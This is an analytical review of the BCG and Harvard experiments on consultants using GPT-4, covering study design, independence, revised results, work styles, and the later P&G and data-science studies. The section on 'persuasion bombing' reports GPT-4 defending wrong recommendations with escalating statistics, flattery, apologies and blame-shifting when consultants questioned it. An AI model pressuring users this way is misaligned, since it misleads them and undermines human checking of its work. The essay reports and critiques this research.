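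The article is also inconsistent about who designed the tasks. It names senior BCG professionals in one passage and the authors, in close collaboration with BCG's leaders, in another.

These descriptions are compatible if they refer to different parts of the work. Lakhani's laboratory routinely uses random assignment and control groups in its field experiments, so he and Dell'Acqua probably designed that part of the study. BCG staff knew what consultants do and had a stock of interview cases, so they probably supplied most of the content. "Advised" may reflect the formal arrangement, in which BCG ran the exercise with its own employees and then gave the authors the data. None of the three descriptions is this specific, so this division of labour is an inference.

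### How independent was the team?

BCG was involved at almost every stage, from recruiting the participants to marking the business case. According to BCG's article, the academics did the analysis, but the contribution statement lists BCG's three employees as contributing to it too. They also helped to revise the manuscript.

BCG had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on adopting AI. Candelon told CXOTalk that he was leading AI projects for technology and telecoms clients alongside his research. The 2023 working paper discloses that Lakhani, one of the two academics who led the analysis, was "an advisor to Boston Consulting Group on AI Strategy and learning engagement". The 2026 article shows that three authors worked for BCG, but it does not repeat the disclosure about Lakhani or explain whether his advisory role had ended.

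Harvard Business School's money made the team less dependent on BCG. The school funded the research "in part," according to the working paper, which names no other funder. BCG contributed at least its consultants' time, about 3,800 hours in total at five hours each.

An ethics board approved the project. This mattered because the participants were employees, their chief executive had encouraged them to volunteer, and the results could affect their bonuses. Ethics review is meant to protect participants, not to verify a study's findings.

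Preregistration gives some protection against researchers choosing whichever measure looks best. In the working paper, the team used its preregistered measures to run 108 analyses of answer quality on the shoe tasks, covering each of the 18 questions with human and GPT-4 marks and three sets of statistical controls. AI improved quality in every analysis. The preregistration was not public when the paper came out, but the team offered it on request and promised to release it once a journal had accepted the article or an embargo had ended. It lacks a detailed description of the tasks, so readers can't use it to confirm that the team had classified them as inside or outside the frontier beforehand, and must rely on the team's account of the pretests.

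In the working paper, two people marked each answer to the shoe tasks, and the markers included BCG staff and MBA students. The gains in quality were 38% for the GPT only group and 42.5% for GPT + overview, which is where the "40%" in BCG's article and early news coverage came from. For the journal version, MBA students did all the original marking, with three for each answer, and both gains fell by eight or nine percentage points. The benefit therefore remained without BCG's markers, but because the number of markers also changed, the drop doesn't show that BCG staff had been generous to the AI users. After feedback that the marks were subjective, the team also brought in the product-design students, whose marks confirmed the benefit.

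BCG consultants decided whether each answer to the business case was correct, but they had little room for bias because participants had to pick one of three brands. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and its grades matched the consultants' more than 97% of the time. The evidence that the tasks resemble real consulting is less independent because it comes largely from BCG, including a survey of 11 of its managing directors and partners.

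An editor and two referees at *Organization Science* suggested improvements to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. According to the dates printed on the paper, the journal received the manuscript on 18 December 2025 and accepted it on 27 January 2026, after one listed revision.

The team also published the business-case result, which was unflattering to AI and to BCG's own consultants. This is some evidence of independence, since a firm that wanted only good news could have left the result out, but it is limited because the team had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. BCG wrote that its researchers knew the model was likely to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. BCG also sells help with adopting AI, and the overall message that AI brings large gains but is risky to adopt without care suits that business.

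BCG's interpretation went further than the working paper in at least one place. The paper reports that, in the shoe tasks, keeping more of GPT-4's text was associated with higher marks. BCG concluded that human efforts to improve the output "decrease quality", and advised companies to leave most of the AI's text alone on tasks it has mastered. The experiment can't support that conclusion because the researchers did not randomly assign people to edit more or less. Consultants who edited heavily may have started with worse drafts or been less skilled at prompting.

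## What the team published after September 2023

Between September 2023 and March 2026, the team turned its working paper into a journal article and wrote three more papers about the same trial. In new experiments, four of the academics studied Procter & Gamble and two of the BCG authors studied more BCG consultants.

### How the 2026 article differs from the working paper

Both versions of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reach the same main conclusions, but the reported gain in quality on the shoe tasks fell from more than 40% in the 2023 abstract to an average of 32% in the 2026 journal article.

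| Gain in quality on the shoe tasks | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT only, human markers | 38% | 29.9% |
| GPT + overview, human markers | 42.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT only, GPT-4 as marker | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| GPT + overview, GPT-4 as marker | 18.6% | 19% |
| Weaker half of AI users, compared with their own baseline | 43% | 31% |
| Stronger half of AI users, compared with their own baseline | 17% | 11% |

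The authors removed the percentages by skill level from the abstract, so the 2026 figures in the last two rows come from the HBS AI Institute.

The article doesn't explain why the gain shrank. The most likely cause is the change of human markers, because GPT-4's marks hardly changed. The GPT + overview group's lead over the control group fell from 1.75 points in the working paper to 1.48 in the article, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the drop in the percentage gain. The rest comes from the rise in the control group's average, from about 4.1 to 4.4, which makes any given lead smaller in percentage terms.

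Weaker performers still gained the most, and the article now compares this result with other researchers' findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI helped less skilled customer-support staff and made little difference to skilled ones. Choi and Schwarcz found that it helped weak law students and hurt strong ones. But Otis and colleagues found that among small-business owners in Kenya, high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers did worse. So whether AI narrows gaps between workers seems to depend on the kind of work.

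Two findings from 2023 are missing from the main text of the article. Consultants with GPT-4 had better shoe ideas on average, but their ideas were more alike, as measured by software that compares the meaning of texts. That matters to a company that collects suggestions from many employees, since it gains little from receiving the same good idea repeatedly. The working paper also reported that the prompting lesson led people to copy and paste more of GPT-4's text.

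In the article, the researchers also caution that their results may not carry over to a call centre or a factory, because BCG rewards good work delivered on time rather than fast work. They add that BCG encouraged its consultants to take part, whereas men and people who are confident with technology are more likely to take up AI when the choice is theirs. In the working paper, the researchers had written that AI could "complement or even displace" human work inside the frontier. In the article's introduction they mention only complementing it, although in the discussion they cite evidence that generative AI has reduced work and pay for some freelancers.

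Both versions use the same 2023 data. The article doesn't report rerunning the business case on a newer model, so it can't show whether the case would still lie outside the frontier.

### What the authors said in public

A few weeks after the working paper came out, Martinez and Mezitis (2023) interviewed three of the Harvard authors for *Harvard Business School Partners with BCG on AI Productivity Study*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson.

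Lakhani was the most optimistic. He expected AI to "unlock a ton more potential" for people who knew how to use it. He attributed the poor results on the business case to how people had used the tool, saying that it came without a user guide and people treated it like Google.

McFowland was more cautious. He pointed out that getting to the wrong answer faster is not much of a benefit, and he hesitated to call AI a revolution because earlier technologies had changed people's lives less than expected. He also thought some tasks would always lie outside the frontier, and that the difficulty was in knowing which ones.

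Lakhani's explanation is only partly convincing. The control group did well on the case, so the consultants with GPT-4 presumably could have caught its mistakes. But the team had picked a case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and a lesson in using the tool did not help. A trial of one model in one spring can't settle whether AI is a revolution, because that disagreement is about the future.

The newspaper also misreported the main result. It said that 40% of the trial group had produced better work, but 40% was the average size of the gain.

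### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Dell'Acqua told Martinez and Mezitis that centaurs and cyborgs were both "potentially successful" ways to work with AI. The team's later paper on the subject is less favourable to cyborgs and adds a third type, the self-automator, who hands the whole job to the AI.

Steven Randazzo, a doctoral student at Warwick who had helped with the interviews, is the first author of "Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators." Lifshitz, Kellogg, Dell'Acqua, Mollick, Candelon and Lakhani are co-authors. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, cites a version of the paper dated 8 December 2025.

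The paper covers 244 consultants who did the business case with GPT-4. The trial's two AI groups had the same total, so the paper appears to include everyone who had AI for the case, not only those who solved it. The researchers studied time-stamped records of each person's exchanges with the model and follow-up interviews. They classified people by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it.

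| Type | Share | Who decided what to do | Who decided how | Skills gained, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | The consultant | Largely the AI | Using AI |
| Centaur | 14% | The consultant | The consultant | Business knowledge |
| Self-automator | 27% | The AI | The AI | None |

Cyborgs broke the case into steps, gave the model a role to play, added data, questioned its answers and asked it to check them. Centaurs asked for general background, a method or help polishing their own text. One centaur asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then calculated it in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of them submitted the model's answer unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

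Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the right brand. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI*, written for MIT Sloan, that their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and that the self-automators' were less persuasive. Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its confident defence of the wrong answer.

The evidence that people should work like centaurs is weak. The researchers didn't assign anyone to a type, and consultants who already knew how to solve the case may have had less reason to hand it over to AI. Their knowledge would then explain both their style and their accuracy. There were also only about 34 centaurs. And because all three groups used AI, which lowered accuracy on this task, being the most accurate of them doesn't show that centaurs did better than consultants without AI.

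The claims about skills are weaker still. Consultants had at most an hour for the case, and those with AI averaged about half an hour. They did no later task without AI to test what they had learned. The records can show that a centaur asked for a formula, and the interviews that people felt they had learned something, but neither shows a lasting change in ability.

Four of the authors nevertheless give companies firm advice in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). They recommend centaur behaviour for high-stakes decisions that need accuracy, cyborg behaviour for creative exploration, and self-automation only for routine work where nobody needs to learn anything. They also warn companies not to judge AI use by the final text alone, because the data may look identical whether someone accepted the first answer or the twentieth.

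Their Fortune article calls this "new research" and doesn't mention that the data are from 2023. It also says that participants didn't receive different instructions about how to work with AI. But of the people in the trial's two AI groups, 125 had received the prompting lesson and 119 had not. If the lesson influenced how people worked, the three types are not purely the result of instinct, contrary to what the article suggests.

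Lifshitz told Walsh that self-automation is probably more common in ordinary workplaces, because the BCG consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. That is plausible, but the case was a one-off exercise for a fictional client, and people may take more care when a real client depends on the answer.

### When consultants questioned GPT-4

A companion paper, "GenAI as a Power Persuader", describes in more detail what happened when people challenged the model. Randazzo wrote it with Kellogg, Lifshitz, Dell'Acqua, Lakhani and Akshita Joshi, a doctoral student at Harvard. According to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, it concerns 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while working on the business case.

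The researchers went through the conversations and labelled the persuasive techniques in the model's replies. They found that GPT-4 usually defended its original recommendation, and that its defence intensified as people kept pushing:

1. At first, the replies supplied more statistics and other information in support of the recommendation.
2. If the consultant persisted, they became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort.
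3. After further questions, they combined a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and feeling, until the conversation resembled a sales pitch.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the consultant had not provided financial data. Lifshitz concluded that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning that companies can't rely on a person to check an AI's work.

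That goes well beyond the evidence. The study shows how one model replied on one case that it tended to get wrong. An adviser who is right will also defend an answer with more data when someone questions it, so the behaviour is only a problem if the model defends wrong answers as readily as right ones. To find that out, the team would need a second case that GPT-4 solves correctly. The team also didn't vary how persuasive the replies were, so it can't say how many people would have found the right answer if GPT-4 had been less insistent.

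The size of the dataset is also a little unclear. Walsh reports 4,339 prompts, which would be about 60 for each of the 72 people. Candelon and colleagues count nearly 5,000 interactions for all 244 consultants, so the 4,339 may include prompts from people outside the group of 72.

The practical advice is sensible, even if the effect is smaller than the researchers think. They suggest checking facts outside the chat, asking the model for neutral answers, and having a separate AI system criticise the first one's work. The paper also complicates Lakhani's earlier view that the errors came from people using the tool badly, because the consultants in this study did what most guides recommend and some still got the wrong answer.

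### Junior staff as teachers

Kellogg and her colleagues used the interviews for a paper titled "Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI", which MIT Sloan (2024) announced in June 2024. All nine original authors except Krayer and Rajendran worked on it with Randazzo.

Companies have often relied on younger employees to show older ones how to use new technology. To find out whether this would work for generative AI, the researchers interviewed 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023 who had used GPT-4 on the business case. They asked the consultants what problems the technology might cause with their managers and how to deal with them, then compared the answers with AI experts' recommendations.

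MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes three weaknesses in the juniors' suggestions. The juniors didn't understand the technology deeply, they wanted to change people's habits rather than the system, and they thought about single projects rather than the whole firm or its suppliers. For example, juniors suggested training users to check the model's answers, while experts would choose a model that links to its sources.

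On that point the persuasion study supports the experts, because it suggests that checking an answer by questioning the model may not work. To deal with inaccuracy, some juniors also recommended using AI to improve material that a person had written, instead of having it write from scratch. The paper treats this as a novice's tactic, which is harder to reconcile with the team's later work, where centaurs used this tactic among others and were the most accurate group.

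The researchers also did not watch juniors teach anyone or ask senior staff the same questions, so the managers might have given worse answers. The interviews show that bright young consultants had not learned how a firm should manage GPT-4 from a few hours of using it, which is unsurprising in the summer of 2023.

### An AI teammate at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Lifshitz, Mollick and Lakhani next worked with seven co-authors on an experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company. Participants in the BCG trial had worked alone. The resulting P&G paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, examines whether AI can provide some of what a human colleague does.

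Between May and July 2024, 826 employees took part in one-day online workshops. The journal article analyses 791 of them, up from 776 in the 2025 working paper. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as coming up with ideas for new products or packaging, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders.

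Expert evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how people had worked on it. The article gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal ahead of about 64% of those by people working alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI |
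|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but AI's benefit to pairs is uncertain because a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if AI made no difference. When someone already had AI, adding a teammate barely changed average quality.

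AI also seems to have broadened people's proposals. R&D staff working without it tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff leaned towards marketing, but both groups produced more balanced ideas when they used it. The researchers attribute most of the gain in quality to better initial ideas, and found little sign that AI helped people choose among them. In the BCG trial, by contrast, AI's advantage was smallest when design students rated individual shoe ideas for creativity.

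People who worked with AI also reported more positive feelings about the task. However, employees had signed up for the workshop to learn about generative AI, and those who worked without it may have enjoyed the day less. The researchers first measured mood after assigning people to groups, so their comparison accounts for any immediate disappointment but not for later boredom.

Two features of the design may have made the AI look more helpful than it was. Everyone who had the tool also received an hour's training in using it, so the results measure the combined effect of access and training. The AI users' proposals were also much longer, and the extra detail may have impressed the evaluators. More importantly, the experiment had no equivalent of the business case outside the frontier. It shows how AI can help on a suitable task, but provides little evidence about what happens when a pair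 gets bad advice, or whether a colleague would notice.

### Consultants as data scientists

Krayer and Candelon worked on a separate BCG experiment that tested whether AI could help consultants do a job they had not trained for. BCG's *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers* (2024) describes the results. The BCG Henderson Institute ran the study with BCG X, the firm's technology arm, and Emma Wiles of Boston University.

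Each of the 480 participating consultants did two of three data-science tasks: writing Python code to combine and clean data, building a model to make predictions, and checking statistical analyses that ChatGPT had produced. Only some had access to ChatGPT with GPT-4. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

The gain was largest in coding. Consultants with AI averaged 86% of the data scientists' score, 49 percentage points more than consultants without it. They also finished about 10% faster than the data scientists. In the prediction task, consultants with AI were 15 percentage points more likely to choose and apply a suitable method. But they were also more likely to be misled, because GPT-4 tended to misinterpret part of the question.

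Earlier that year, Candelon and Lakhani had debated on CXOTalk what generative AI would mean for data scientists. The experiment suggests that companies could give some routine coding to people who aren't specialists, but it doesn't show that they could do without specialists. The data scientists worked without AI, so the results don't show how far ahead they would have been with it. Consultants with AI and some coding background scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices with AI on all three tasks, even when the task involved no code.

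BCG also tested what participants had learned, which the study of cyborgs and centaurs had not done. At the end, everyone answered a question about coding, and those who had done the coding task scored no better than those who hadn't. Participants didn't know there would be a test, and BCG thinks they would probably learn with practice and intention. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that centaurs and cyborgs gained lasting skills from a single session with GPT-4.
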